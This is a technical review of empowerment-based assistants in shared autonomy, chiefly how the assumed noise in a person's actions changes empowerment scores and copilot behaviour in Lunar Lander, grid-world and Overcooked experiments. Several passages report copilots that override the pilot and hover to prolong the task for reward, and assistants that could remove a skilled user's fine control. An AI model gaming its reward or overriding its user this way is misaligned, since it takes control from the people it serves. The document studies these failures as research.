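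The pendulum has two controllable directions in both positions and equal noise throughout, so only the signal-to-noise ratio remains to be checked. The sum Σ 1/gᵢ² is 4.2 for the upright position and 1.2 for the hanging one, and neither is negligible at ρ = 1. Above the crossing at ρ = 12.7, the hanging position has higher empowerment, and the difference approaches 0.28 bits as the assumed noise decreases. The volume measure therefore agrees with the low-noise ranking, and an assistant maximizing it would keep this pendulum hanging even if its motor were weak.

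The joystick settings A and B break the third condition. Setting B has an extra direction, so its lead keeps growing by about one bit each time the noise halves. The slot and the shelf also break it, because the shelf's endpoints are isolated points. As the noise falls, the slot gains bits until all 1,000 endpoints can be told apart, but the shelf stays at 3 bits. With a centimetre of noise, the slot also fails the first condition. If the gripper could stop anywhere along the 7 metres of shelf, the shelf would lead by log₂ 700, or about 9.5 bits, at every sufficiently small noise level, as Daubt and Redder's argument implies.

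The slow and fast joystick settings from the previous section break the second condition, because a higher gain also magnifies the tremor. Small noise isn't enough here, because a state with twice the noise of another loses one bit of empowerment in each direction, whether the noise is a centimetre or a micrometre.

Daubt and Redder's application fits the conditions fairly well. Their simulated drone flew through maps of 5 by 2.5 metres and looked one second ahead, so a centimetre of noise would usually be small compared with the space it could reach. The drone also carried out its own commands, and its model didn't include a human hand. By contrast, an assistant that adjusts the sensitivity of someone's controls, or locks and unlocks axes, changes things that must stay constant for the argument to hold.

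### A constant can matter when the task can end

Even when the noise term doesn't change the ranking of states, it changes the size of every score. For some assistants this makes no difference. Chung and colleagues omit the constant noise term from their score, which they add to a task objective with a fixed weight. Their controller compares plans of equal length, so including the constant would raise every plan's total by the same amount.

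The assumed noise level does matter if the assistant's choices affect how long the task lasts. Suppose a copilot helps a pilot land a spacecraft, and the reward used by Du and colleagues gives the copilot 0.01 per bit of the pilot's empowerment at every step. A landing earns 100 and ends the task, which otherwise ends after 1,000 steps. If hovering gives the pilot 5 bits, hovering for all 1,000 steps earns 0.01 × 5 × 1,000 = 50, so the copilot does better to help the pilot land at once. If a different noise level raises the computed empowerment of the same hovering to 15 bits, hovering earns 150, and the copilot does better to keep the craft in the air.

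Changing the assumed noise can supply those 10 bits. When the signal-to-noise ratio is high, dividing the noise's standard deviation by 32, or 2⁵, adds five bits per direction, which is 10 bits in two dimensions. If the noise is equal everywhere, every position in the air gains about the same 10 bits, so the copilot would rank those positions as before but no longer choose to land. These figures are derived from the reward formula, not from an experiment. The next section covers hovering that researchers observed.

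If the craft can land immediately, hovering earns the copilot more total reward than landing only when empowerment is above 10 bits. If landing takes 200 steps, the threshold rises to 12.5 bits because the copilot also collects the empowerment reward on the way down. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, can remove the incentive to hover. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, 1,000 steps of hovering are worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted steps. This gives a total reward of about 15 at the higher score, and landing immediately is better at either score.

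Leaving the noise term out of the score can also reverse the copilot's preference, because the logarithm of a volume depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. An area of 1 square centimetre is 0.0001 square metres, which gives −13.3 bits, but it is also 100 square millimetres, which gives 6.6 bits. If the reward adds this number at every step, the copilot gains by ending the task quickly when the area is in square metres and by carrying on when it is in square millimetres. Empowerment with the noise term included is never negative and does not depend on the unit, as long as the modeller converts the noise along with the distances.

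Daubt and Redder's experiments provide some evidence that a constant of this kind affects behaviour. Their reward multiplies a navigation reward, which is highest at the target, by log(cV), where V is the volume the drone can reach and c is what they call the safety coefficient. Since log(cV) = log c + log V, changing c shifts the logarithm by the same amount in every state. Noise would have the same effect, because subtracting its entropy amounts to dividing V by a volume that represents the noise. Reducing c from 10 to 0.5 is therefore like assuming noise that fills 20 times the volume.

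| Training reward | Successful flights | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

With a smaller c, the drone flew more safely and generally more slowly. The reward is a product, so a larger c also gives the drone more for being close to the target. This changes the balance between progress and safety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the incentive to prolong a task. Daubt and Redder did no significance tests, and with 100 maps the gap between 89 and 92 per cent may be chance. The 10-point gap between c = 10 and c = 0.5 is less likely to be chance, and those two agents' rewards differed only in a constant that cannot change which state has the largest reachable volume.

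## The shared-autonomy experiments and what they assume about noise

Du and colleagues ran the first experiments in which an assistant used the idea of empowerment to help real people. Their reward weights the person's estimated empowerment by c_emp. In a simple grid world, they estimated empowerment by counting outcomes. Counting would have been too slow for real-time play in Lunar Lander, so there they used a variance proxy, the spread of final states over random simulated action sequences. Neither calculation includes a noise level for the person.

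### Clearing a path to an unknown goal

In the grid world, a simulated person heads straight for a goal square, but heavy blocks stand in the way. The assistant can move a block to any adjacent free square. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. To estimate the person's empowerment, it samples 1,000 trajectories, counts the distinct final arrangements of the person and blocks, and takes the logarithm of that count.

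Du and colleagues compared this assistant with several that infer the person's goal, which start with a list of candidate goals and update the probability of each as the person moves. The person began boxed in, either in a corner by two blocks or in the centre by four. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The average step counts in the table exclude failed trials.

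| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
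| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference works best when the list of candidate goals is short and contains the true goal. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes puts a block on top of the goal. The person then waits beside the block and gives no further clue, so nothing changes until time runs out. The empowerment assistant does not depend on such a list, but it helps more slowly because it clears space in general rather than a path to one square.

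Every move in the grid succeeds, so this test involves no noise. An anonymous reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper remarked that counting sampled final states seems to work only in deterministic environments. The reviewer also asked how the variance proxy would do in the grid world, and the published version reports the result. The proxy's one failure in the corner came from a block placed on the goal, the same mistake that goal inference makes.

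The grid was also small. When Myers and colleagues raised the number of blocks to between 5 and 10 in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Du and colleagues' method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

### Sharing the controls of a lunar lander

In Lunar Lander, the player steers a spacecraft to a randomly placed landing site between two flags. At each step the player has six possible actions, which combine the main engine (on or off) with the left thruster, the right thruster or neither. The game runs at 50 steps a second for at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds. On their project page, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues attribute the game's difficulty to human reaction times, sensitive controls and the lander's speed.

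The copilot chooses from the same six actions. It receives the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, whether the legs touch the ground, and the pilot's last 20 inputs, which cover 0.4 seconds of play. It is not given the landing site, but since its reward depends on landing there, it can learn to use the pilot's inputs as a clue to the goal. The reviewer who asked about the proxy therefore saw the copilot as a mixture of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance.

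The method for sharing control comes from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). The copilot learns to estimate the long-term value of each action. It passes on the pilot's input unless that input is much worse than the best available action. In that case, it substitutes the most similar action that is good enough. This can protect the pilot from some mistakes. For example, if the pilot accidentally cuts the main engine just above the ground, the copilot can keep it running without knowing where the pilot meant to land.

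Du and colleagues add the empowerment bonus to this method. At each state they simulate ten random rollouts, which are short runs with randomly chosen actions, and compute the variance of the lander's final positions. Because the pilot and copilot steer the same craft with the same actions, this score cannot separate the pilot's influence from the copilot's. The estimate is also rough because it uses only ten rollouts. If the final positions follow a bell curve, the standard error of the variance is 47 per cent of the variance (√(2/9)), although training over many states averages out much of this error.

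### Pilots with known faults

Before recruiting people, Du and colleagues tested the copilot with simulated pilots that Reddy and colleagues had designed. They first trained a pilot that could see the landing site, then impaired it in various ways:

- **Noop** does nothing.
- **Laggy** repeats its previous action with probability 0.85 at each step.
- **Noisy** takes a wrong action with probability 0.3.
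- **Sensor** fires the side thrusters towards the landing site but never uses the main engine.

They trained copilots with each of these pilots for 500 episodes, with and without the bonus, and then paired every copilot with every pilot. The table gives each pilot's percentage of successful landings with its best copilot, over 100 episodes and averaged over ten training runs.

| Pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
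|---|---|---|---|
| Unimpaired | 58.2 | – | – |
| Noop | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Laggy | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Noisy | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Sensor | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The Noisy pilot, whose slips are a severe form of actuator noise, gained most from the bonus. At 50 steps a second, it takes about 15 wrong actions every second. If the wrong action is equally likely to be any of the other five, one input carries at most 1.01 bits, compared with log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits for an exact pilot. But a person who presses the wrong key usually holds it for longer than a fiftieth of a second, so the Noisy pilot's errors are shorter and cancel out faster than a person's would.

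Part of the 22-point gain may come from a weak baseline, since the copilot without the bonus left the Noisy pilot worse off than no copilot at all. In the 2018 study by Reddy and colleagues, a copilot without any empowerment term raised the Noisy pilot's success rate from 15 to 24 per cent, although the training settings differed. Du and colleagues also tried values of c_emp from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the best, 0.001, while the copilot without the bonus had no equivalent setting to tune.

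The bonus made almost no difference for the Laggy pilot. Lag differs from noise because the pilot takes the right action, but too late. A copilot trained only to land already tripled this pilot's success rate.

### Twenty people and two copilots

Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people, aged 21 to 49, who practised for 25 episodes and played 50 with each of two copilots, one with the bonus (c_emp = 0.001) and one without it. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell the participants how the copilots differed. Success rates averaged 33 per cent with the bonus (standard deviation 7) and 17 per cent without it (standard deviation 9), a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001).

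People never flew alone in the study, so it doesn't measure how much either copilot helped them. Both copilots had trained for 500 episodes with the Laggy pilot before flying with people, and they kept learning during the 50 episodes. Another reviewer questioned whether so few episodes could have changed them much. If they didn't, the 16-point difference comes mainly from what each copilot learned with a simulated pilot whose fault was lag.

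Participants also rated their agreement with seven statements about each copilot, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). With seven comparisons, one may look significant by chance, so Du and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests.

| Statement, in brief | With bonus | Without bonus | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had enough control of the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.175 |
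| The copilot often overrode useful inputs | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.371 |
| The copilot helped too little | 3 | 3.45 | 0.98 |
| The copilot helped too much | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.84 |
| The copilot improved over time | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.672 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.007 |
| The copilot improved my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.21 |

Only the statement about making parts of the task easier passes the usual threshold of 0.05. The statement about control, which is closest to what empowerment is supposed to measure, had the largest difference in ratings but doesn't pass after correction. With 20 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Participants' comments suggest that the copilot with the bonus steadied the lander but gave them less control over the side thrusters. When asked directly whether they preferred this copilot, participants gave an average rating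 of 4.9, and the most common answer was 7.

When Du and colleagues raised c_emp, the copilot did more to stabilise the craft. If they set it too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. This reflects the incentive to prolong a task that the previous section derived from the reward formula. The variance proxy adds a second incentive to stay in the air, as the reviewer who raised the proxy's limits pointed out, because many rollouts near the landing site end in the same place, which makes the variance low. With c_emp at 0.001, the reward for landing outweighed both incentives.

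### What the variance adds together

The variance proxy treats every source of spread alike. Let A be the person's action sequence and S the final position along one axis. The law of total variance splits the spread of S into two parts:

Var(S) = Var(E[S | A]) + E[Var(S | A)].

E[S | A] is the average endpoint of a given sequence. The first term, the control variance, measures how far apart these averages are. The second, the noise variance, is the average variance of the endpoint noise. The proof splits an endpoint's deviation from the overall mean into its deviation from its own sequence's average and that average's deviation from the overall mean. Squaring the sum and averaging gives the two terms. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from each sequence's own average have mean zero.

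Total variance adds control and noise, whereas empowerment depends on their ratio. Consider two states with Gaussian choices and Gaussian noise:

| | Control variance | Noise variance | Total variance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 4 | 1 | 5 | ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits |
| Second state | 1 | 9 | 10 | ½ log₂ (10/9) = 0.08 bits |

An assistant that used the variance would take the person to the second state, where they have almost no control. The reviewer gave the example of a wheelchair that tries to empower its occupant. A pedestrian crossing almost always gets the occupant to the other side, while crossing through traffic has many possible outcomes. The variance is higher in traffic, but the drivers produce most of it.

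Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes a high signal-to-noise ratio and homogeneous noise, meaning the same noise in every state. Homogeneous noise removes the problem in the table. If the noise variance N is the same everywhere and V is the total variance, the information is ½ log₂(V/N), which increases with V. The proxy therefore ranks states correctly along a single axis at any signal-to-noise ratio.

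With more than one axis, a high signal-to-noise ratio can make the proxy's ranking worse. The simplified pendulum from the previous section has squared gains of 8.94 and 0.24 when upright, and 2.77 and 1.16 when hanging. If random pushes have equal variance, the control variance is proportional to the sum of the squared gains, which is 9.18 upright and 3.93 hanging. The proxy therefore ranks the upright position higher at every noise level. Empowerment is also higher for the upright position at low signal-to-noise ratios, but above P/N = 12.7 it is higher for the hanging position.

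To support the proxy, Du and colleagues compared it with a known empowerment landscape for a pendulum. Both peak at the upright position and are low where the pendulum has too little energy to swing over the top. The match is reasonable, but it covers only one landscape. The proxy also has no noise level, so it cannot reproduce the inversion that Salge and colleagues found.

The proxy has a practical advantage over empowerment in a simulation like Lunar Lander because it stays finite when there is no noise, so Du and colleagues didn't have to assume a noise level to get a usable value. However, doubling the distances between endpoints multiplies the variance by four, while it adds only 1 bit of empowerment per axis when noise is low. A copilot rewarded for variance therefore has much more to gain from extra reach than one rewarded for empowerment.

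### Adding the pilot's errors to the rollouts

If Du and colleagues had simulated the Noisy pilot's slips in the random rollouts, the score would have been the same. In a rollout, each intended action is equally likely to be any of the six. If a slip replaces it with one of the other five at random, the executed action is still equally likely to be any of the six. The final positions therefore have the same distribution, and so the same variance, with or without slips.

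Slips change only the share of the endpoint's variance that the pilot controls. Suppose each thrust shifts the endpoint by a fixed amount. With a slip probability of 0.3, the average effect of an intended action shrinks to 1 − 0.3 − 0.3/5 = 0.64 of its size without slips, so the pilot controls 0.64² ≈ 41 per cent of the variance and the other 59 per cent is noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is 0.69, far below the high ratio that the proxy assumes.

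Adding the Laggy pilot's fault to the rollouts would raise the proxy, even though the pilot has less command of the craft. A pilot that repeats its last action with probability 0.85 holds each action for 6.7 steps on average, so thrusts in the same direction build up instead of cancelling out. In a simplified craft whose velocity is the sum of its thrusts, the variance of the final velocity in a long rollout, and therefore the proxy, grows by a factor of (1 + 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or about 12. The control variance stays the same, so all of the increase is noise.

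A score based on the ratio would not necessarily have produced a better copilot. In the simplified craft, slips account for the same share of the variance in every state, so the ratio is constant and can't help the copilot choose between states. The pendulum in the previous section, whose only noise was tremor, had the same problem. A useful score would need another source of noise, or effects, such as those of the ground, that make slips more harmful in some states than in others.

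The presence of the ground probably explains much of the bonus's effect on the Noisy pilot. In free flight, the lander's current velocity shifts all ten endpoints by the same distance and leaves their variance unchanged. Once the lander is low and fast enough to crash within a rollout, the endpoints bunch together and the bonus falls. The bonus therefore rewards the copilot for avoiding fast descents, and in the user study the copilot did slow the lander down. A slower craft gives any pilot more time to correct a slip, even though the score is calculated without accounting for slips.

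### What Du and colleagues varied

The Lunar Lander experiments varied the pilot's faults, the value of c_emp and whether the copilot received the bonus. They didn't vary the noise assumed in the empowerment estimate, because the variance proxy has no such setting. Changing the assumed noise can change both how much a state's score counts relative to landing and which state scores highest. Changing c_emp affects only the first, because it multiplies every state's score by the same number.

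The rise from 8.5 to 30.7 per cent is good evidence that a score which ignores human noise can still help a noisy pilot, but it doesn't show how sensitive the copilot is to that omission. To measure that, researchers would have to train several copilots whose scores assume different slip rates, and pair each with the same Noisy pilot. If they all landed equally often, the assumption would matter little in this game. The researchers would also need a score other than total variance, which random slips leave unchanged.

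### Scores taken from real commands

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, avoid assuming a noise level by measuring information in people's recorded commands. Their subject is the interface that translates a command, such as a mouse movement or a hand gesture, into an action. They score an interface by the mutual information between the command x_t and the change of state that follows:

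I(x_t; (s_t, s_{t+1})) = I(s_t; x_t) + I(x_t; s_{t+1} | s_t).

The last term measures the influence of the command on the next state, a one-step form of effective empowerment. It is the same for an ordinary keyboard and for one with its keys shuffled, because each key still types one letter. The term I(s_t; x_t) distinguishes them, assuming people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them. Noise in the person's behaviour lowers this term and so counts against the interface.

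This measure still doesn't isolate actuator noise. It uses the command the device receives, which already includes any tremor or slip. A slip that changes the command also changes the next state, so it counts the same as an intended command in the influence term. A slip can lower the score only by making commands less predictable from the situation, which also happens when a person keeps changing their mind.

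Twelve people tested the method by steering a cursor with a mouse whose directions had been rotated by a random angle. Each person tried five random rotations for ten episodes each. In a separate phase, the program searched for a better rotation, testing up to 30 candidates for ten episodes each. Although the program had no information about the targets, people ended up much closer to them with the rotations it found than with the random ones. Across users and rotations, the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with performance. The program usually settled on either no rotation or a half-turn, which people find easy to reverse in their heads.

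Reddy and colleagues also applied the score to recordings from the 2018 Lunar Lander study and found that people with higher scores did worse. The copilot in that study prevented crashes by ignoring many of the pilot's commands, which reduced the pilot's influence on the next state. But a pilot who doesn't crash keeps some influence over the rest of the game. When the researchers measured information about the state up to 1,000 steps later, the correlation became positive. They conclude that choosing this delay requires knowing in advance how soon people want their commands to take effect. The choice of delay can therefore reverse a ranking even with real commands and no assumed noise.

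### Copilots without empowerment

Most other recent shared-control studies have used different methods. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people playing Lunar Lander landed successfully 14 per cent of the time alone and 68.2 per cent with a copilot that used no empowerment term. These rates aren't comparable with Du and colleagues' 17 and 33 per cent, because the copilots and game settings differed. With the copilot, time ran out before landing in 13.8 per cent of trials, which never happened when people flew alone. A copilot can therefore keep a craft in the air too long even when it isn't rewarded for empowerment.

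*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which 12 people used a game controller to move a cursor to targets over 4,320 trials. There were five conditions: no assistance, three automatic methods, and one in which participants set the level of assistance. None of these used empowerment. The user study by Ellis and colleagues did, but its assistant suggested code rather than helping people move a cursor.

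Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reviewed work on empowerment as assistance in November 2026. They note that Du and colleagues used the diversity of final states as a proxy instead of computing channel capacity, and that Franzmeyer and colleagues' 2022 work on altruistic agents used a similar proxy. No published study appears to have varied the noise assumed for a person and measured how well the resulting assistant helped.

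### Two recent noise assumptions

Outside shared control, *VIScore* (2026) shows how a wrong noise level can enter a calculation unnoticed. It uses empowerment to evaluate world models, which are learned simulators that a robot can use for planning. It treats small changes to a sequence of actions as the signal and the model's prediction errors as the noise. Those errors are available for a single step, while the effects of the actions build up over several steps. Comparing the two directly would set the noise far too low and inflate every signal-to-noise ratio, so the method first rescales the errors to cover the same number of steps.

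Even after this correction, empowerment on three tasks correlated strongly with success (0.82 to 0.95) only up to a threshold, which ranged from 59 to 129 nats (about 85 to 186 bits). Above the threshold, the correlation fell to between 0.31 and 0.44, so the method treats all scores above 82 nats as equal. The tasks were simulated and had no human operator, but the results suggest that a difference between two very large scores may mean little.

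In Yang and colleagues' grid worlds with a simulated user and a bystander, the noise comes from assumed behaviour. To score an agent, their program tries each possible first move, then has everyone, including that agent, move at random for two more steps, and measures how much the final position reveals about the first move. The agent's own later moves therefore count as noise, whereas Du and colleagues' proxy counts all random moves as control.

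On an endless grid with no obstacles and four possible moves at each step, a person who chooses three moves exactly can reach 16 squares, which gives 4 bits. If the calculation instead assumes that the same person chooses only the first move and the other two are random, the final square carries 0.62 bits of information about the first move.

The assumption about the bystander may also have changed what the assistant did. In one version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant that inferred the user's goal reduced the bystander's influence in 96 per cent of environments when it could freeze the bystander and 58 per cent when it couldn't. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment did so in 27 per cent with freezing and 31 per cent without. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation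 already assumed random movement. They didn't test this by training an assistant with a different model of the bystander, and the two assistants also had different objectives, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

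## Setting the noise level, and measures that depend on it less

Anyone who builds an assistant around empowerment has to assume some noise level for the user's actions, and a deterministic model assumes zero. If the assumed noise is too low, the assistant works to provide distinctions that the person cannot use. If it is too high, the empowerment score underestimates what a skilled user can do, and the assistant may take fine control away from that user.

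The earlier example of the slot and the shelf shows roughly how much empowerment a person loses when a copilot assumes the wrong noise level. If the copilot assumes 0.1 millimetres of endpoint noise when the person's is 1 millimetre, it chooses the slot, and the person loses at least 1.2 bits. If it assumes 1 millimetre for a watchmaker whose noise is 0.1 millimetres, it keeps her at the shelf, and she loses 1.6 bits. The two mistakes are about equally bad when measured in bits.

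The second mistake is harder to notice. With the first, a person who keeps missing in the slot will complain, and the recordings will show the misses. But a watchmaker who has lost the fine setting can make only coarse movements, so her recordings fit the assumption that she is imprecise. An engineer would have to restore the setting and watch how she uses it to find out whether the assumption is wrong.

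### Bits per second, counted and measured

One check on a noiseless count is to compare it with the rate at which people convey information. The Lunar Lander pilot chooses among six actions 50 times a second, which allows 50 × log₂ 6 = 129 bits per second. The game's standard version, described in Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, has four actions, which would allow 100. With six actions, one second of play has 6⁵⁰ possible action sequences, a 39-digit number. Many of them take the craft to almost the same place, but a noiseless model in which every sequence had its own endpoint would give the pilot an empowerment of 129 bits over that second. Du and colleagues never counted the sequences, because they used the variance proxy in the game.

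Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed decades of measurements and concluded that people act at about 10 bits per second. In one of their examples, a fast typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
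|---|---|
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Tetris, top-ranked players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 |
| StarCraft, at the height of a battle | about 17 |
| Speech | 39 |
| Lunar Lander input, counted without noise | 129 |

Zheng and Meister consider such estimates reliable to within a factor of two and note that the figure for speech includes some redundancy. They avoid the bin-width problem described earlier by counting only differences that matter to a given task. For example, they count striking a different key, but not striking the same key in 92 milliseconds instead of 91.

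The movement tasks are the closest to using a joystick. They come from the psychologist Paul Fitts, who in 1954 had people move their forearms back and forth between small targets as fast as they could. Fitts's law, which grew out of this work, says that the time a movement takes increases with the logarithm of the distance divided by the width of the target. Researchers still use it to compare pointing devices. They calculate

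throughput = log₂(d/w + 1) / t, where w = 4.133 s.

Here d is the distance to the target, t is the movement time and s is the standard deviation of the points where the person clicks.

The constant 4.133 is √(2πe), which appeared earlier as the number of standard deviations per option. The numerator is the upper bound used for the halving system, applied to a range of length d. A pointing study therefore comes close to measuring the empowerment of a single movement along a line. Someone who moves 20 centimetres with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres conveys 4.65 bits, and if the movement takes 0.8 seconds, their throughput is 5.8 bits per second.

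Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, measured throughput for 48 people with a mouse and with Brainfingers, a headband that turns forehead tension, eye movements and a little brain activity into pointer movements. With targets along a line, people averaged 6.03 bits per second with the mouse and 0.35 with the headband. With targets in a circle, they averaged 5.17 and 0.43.

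The same people were 12 to 17 times slower with the brain–computer interface than with the mouse. Practice explains some of the difference, because all of them knew how to use a mouse and none had used a brain–computer interface before. A noise level therefore describes a person with a particular device and amount of practice, so an engineer can't reuse one joystick's noise level for another without checking.

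### What the measured rates leave open

At 10 bits per second, a person has about 1,000 options in a second of play, while a noiseless count of inputs gives 6⁵⁰. This is good evidence that the noiseless count is far too high. Strictly, the measured rate is a lower limit on empowerment, because it reflects how people actually behaved, as effective empowerment does. The argument for treating it as an upper limit is that similar rates have been found in many tasks, several of them performed by champions.

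The rate also omits differences in action that don't affect the task's result. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key harder adds nothing to a typist's rate because it doesn't change the text. In Lunar Lander, however, holding a key for a fiftieth of a second longer changes where the craft ends up. A noiseless model treats this difference as a choice, whether or not the pilot intended it.

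Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but expects much higher rates for activities such as walking, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Steering a joystick involves both deliberate and unconscious control.

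The rate may also vary with the difficulty of the task. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied people who continuously followed a moving target. They separated the information people used to correct errors from the information people could predict, and found that the error-correcting part increased as the task became harder. A pilot may therefore convey more information in gusty air than in calm air.

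An engineer could not work out what noise to put in the model even from an exact rate, because different faults can produce the same rate. For example, a Lunar Lander pilot who conveys 10 bits per second, or 0.2 bits per step, might choose afresh at every step and get the action wrong 61 per cent of the time. Such a pilot could hardly keep the main engine running. Another pilot with the same rate might never make a mistake but need 0.26 seconds for each choice, and could run the engine for as long as necessary.

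How much information Du and colleagues' simulated pilots could convey depends heavily on the type of fault. The Noisy pilot could convey up to 1.01 bits per input, or about 50 bits per second, which is five times the human estimate. The Laggy pilot takes a new action at only 15 per cent of steps, so it could convey at most 19 bits per second. By this measure, the Laggy pilot is more like a person than the Noisy pilot is.

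### Measuring the noise and testing the choice

No published study appears to have measured its users' actuator noise and used the result to compute empowerment for an assistant. The procedure below is a proposal that combines the method of pointing studies with the formulas used so far.

1. Ask the person to repeat a set of specified movements, using the device they will share with the copilot.
2. For each movement, measure how far the endpoints spread around that person's own average.
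3. Repeat this for the settings and positions between which the copilot will choose.
4. Calculate empowerment over the whole plausible range of noise, and report whether the copilot's preferred action changes.

The experimenter has to specify the movements because otherwise a change of mind would be counted as noise. The spread should be measured around the person's own average endpoint because a consistent error is not noise. Someone who always stops 2 centimetres too far to the right still has endpoints that are easy to tell apart.

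The model needs a separate entry for occasional slips. Suppose a person makes 39 movements with a spread of 2 millimetres and one in which a slip leaves the gripper 20 centimetres away. The standard deviation of all 40 endpoints is about 3 centimetres. Using this figure in a Gaussian model would lower the person's score by almost 4 bits in each direction because of a single slip.

Measurements at two joystick gains can separate tremor from the noise that enters later. In the earlier model, the endpoint variance is g²N_a + N_s, where g is the gain, N_a is the tremor variance and N_s is the variance of the later noise. If the endpoint variance is 0.05 at a gain of 1 and 0.17 at a gain of 2, the difference of 0.12 is 3N_a, so N_a is 0.04 and N_s is 0.01. This assumes that the person's hand is equally steady at both gains, and measuring at a third gain would test this.

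The movements should also use feedback in the same way as the model. If people watch the gripper and correct it as it moves, their corrections reduce the spread of endpoints. That spread is the right noise level for a model in which the person chooses among targets, but not for one in which the person chooses every push in advance and an error enters at each step.

More repetitions narrow the plausible range. Pino and colleagues used eight movements at each level of difficulty and 40 in each test. If the errors are Gaussian, eight repetitions give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.66 to 2.04 times the measured spread, and forty repetitions narrow it to 0.82 to 1.28 times.

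Suppose a person's measured spread is 0.2 millimetres and the copilot has to choose between the slot and the shelf, whose scores cross at a spread between 0.30 and 0.35 millimetres. With eight repetitions, the true spread could be from 0.13 to 0.41 millimetres, so either place could score higher. With 40, the range is 0.16 to 0.26 millimetres, and the slot scores higher throughout. If the choice were still uncertain after more measurements, the copilot could leave the gripper where it is or let the person choose.

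The engineer should also check the copilot's overall behaviour, because changing the noise level can affect whether it lands or hovers even when the ranking of positions stays the same. Fatigue and practice also change the noise, so one measurement won't stay accurate indefinitely. The test described earlier, which varied the noise in an offline estimator, came close to the last step of this procedure, but it tracked the average score rather than which place scored highest.

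### Learning influence from behaviour

Effective empowerment avoids an explicit noise setting by measuring the influence that people's recorded actions have. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses

I(a; s⁺ | s),

the information that the person's current action a gives about a later state s⁺, when the current state s is known. The later state comes from a random number of steps ahead, while the person and the assistant both carry on with their usual behaviour. The assistant tries to maximise the sum of this quantity over time.

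Myers and colleagues estimate empowerment with neural networks that learn to distinguish states that followed a given moment from states taken from other moments. One network receives the person's action as input and another does not. If including the action makes the state that followed look much more likely, the action had a lot of influence, and the assistant receives a high reward. The data already include tremor in the gripper's path, so nobody has to specify it.

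They tested the method in Overcooked, where the assistant moves ingredients and dishes around the kitchen for a simulated cook trained by imitation. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
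| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test it with real people, whose behaviour may differ from the simulation. Overcooked also has only a few discrete actions, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work for someone with a shaky hand on a joystick.

The method assumes that the assistant can see the person's actions. These are executed actions, as in Reddy and colleagues' interface score, so slips can count as influence. Suppose a person always means to push the stick right but slips and pushes it left 30 per cent of the time. Their intention never varies, so it carries no information about where the gripper goes. The recorded pushes carry 0.88 bits about where it goes, because they vary and each one moves the gripper.

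Myers and colleagues also prove that the person's average reward is at least (e/β)√E, where E is the effective empowerment summed over time and e is about 2.718. The proof assumes a sufficiently long horizon, goals spread evenly over all the states, and a person who can eventually reach every state. It also assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but not always. The number β describes how strongly they favour the better ones. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about human reliability that the training method doesn't need.

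Recorded behaviour can also leave out abilities that the person hasn't used. If a surgeon has only ever used the robotic arm to pass cups, the recordings show coarse movements between a few places. An assistant trained on them has no reason to preserve her fine control. The omission can become permanent if the assistant then removes the fine setting, as in the watchmaker's case. Yang and colleagues hold the user's and bystander's behaviour fixed while their assistant learns, but note that real people may adapt.

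### Choices left to a programmer

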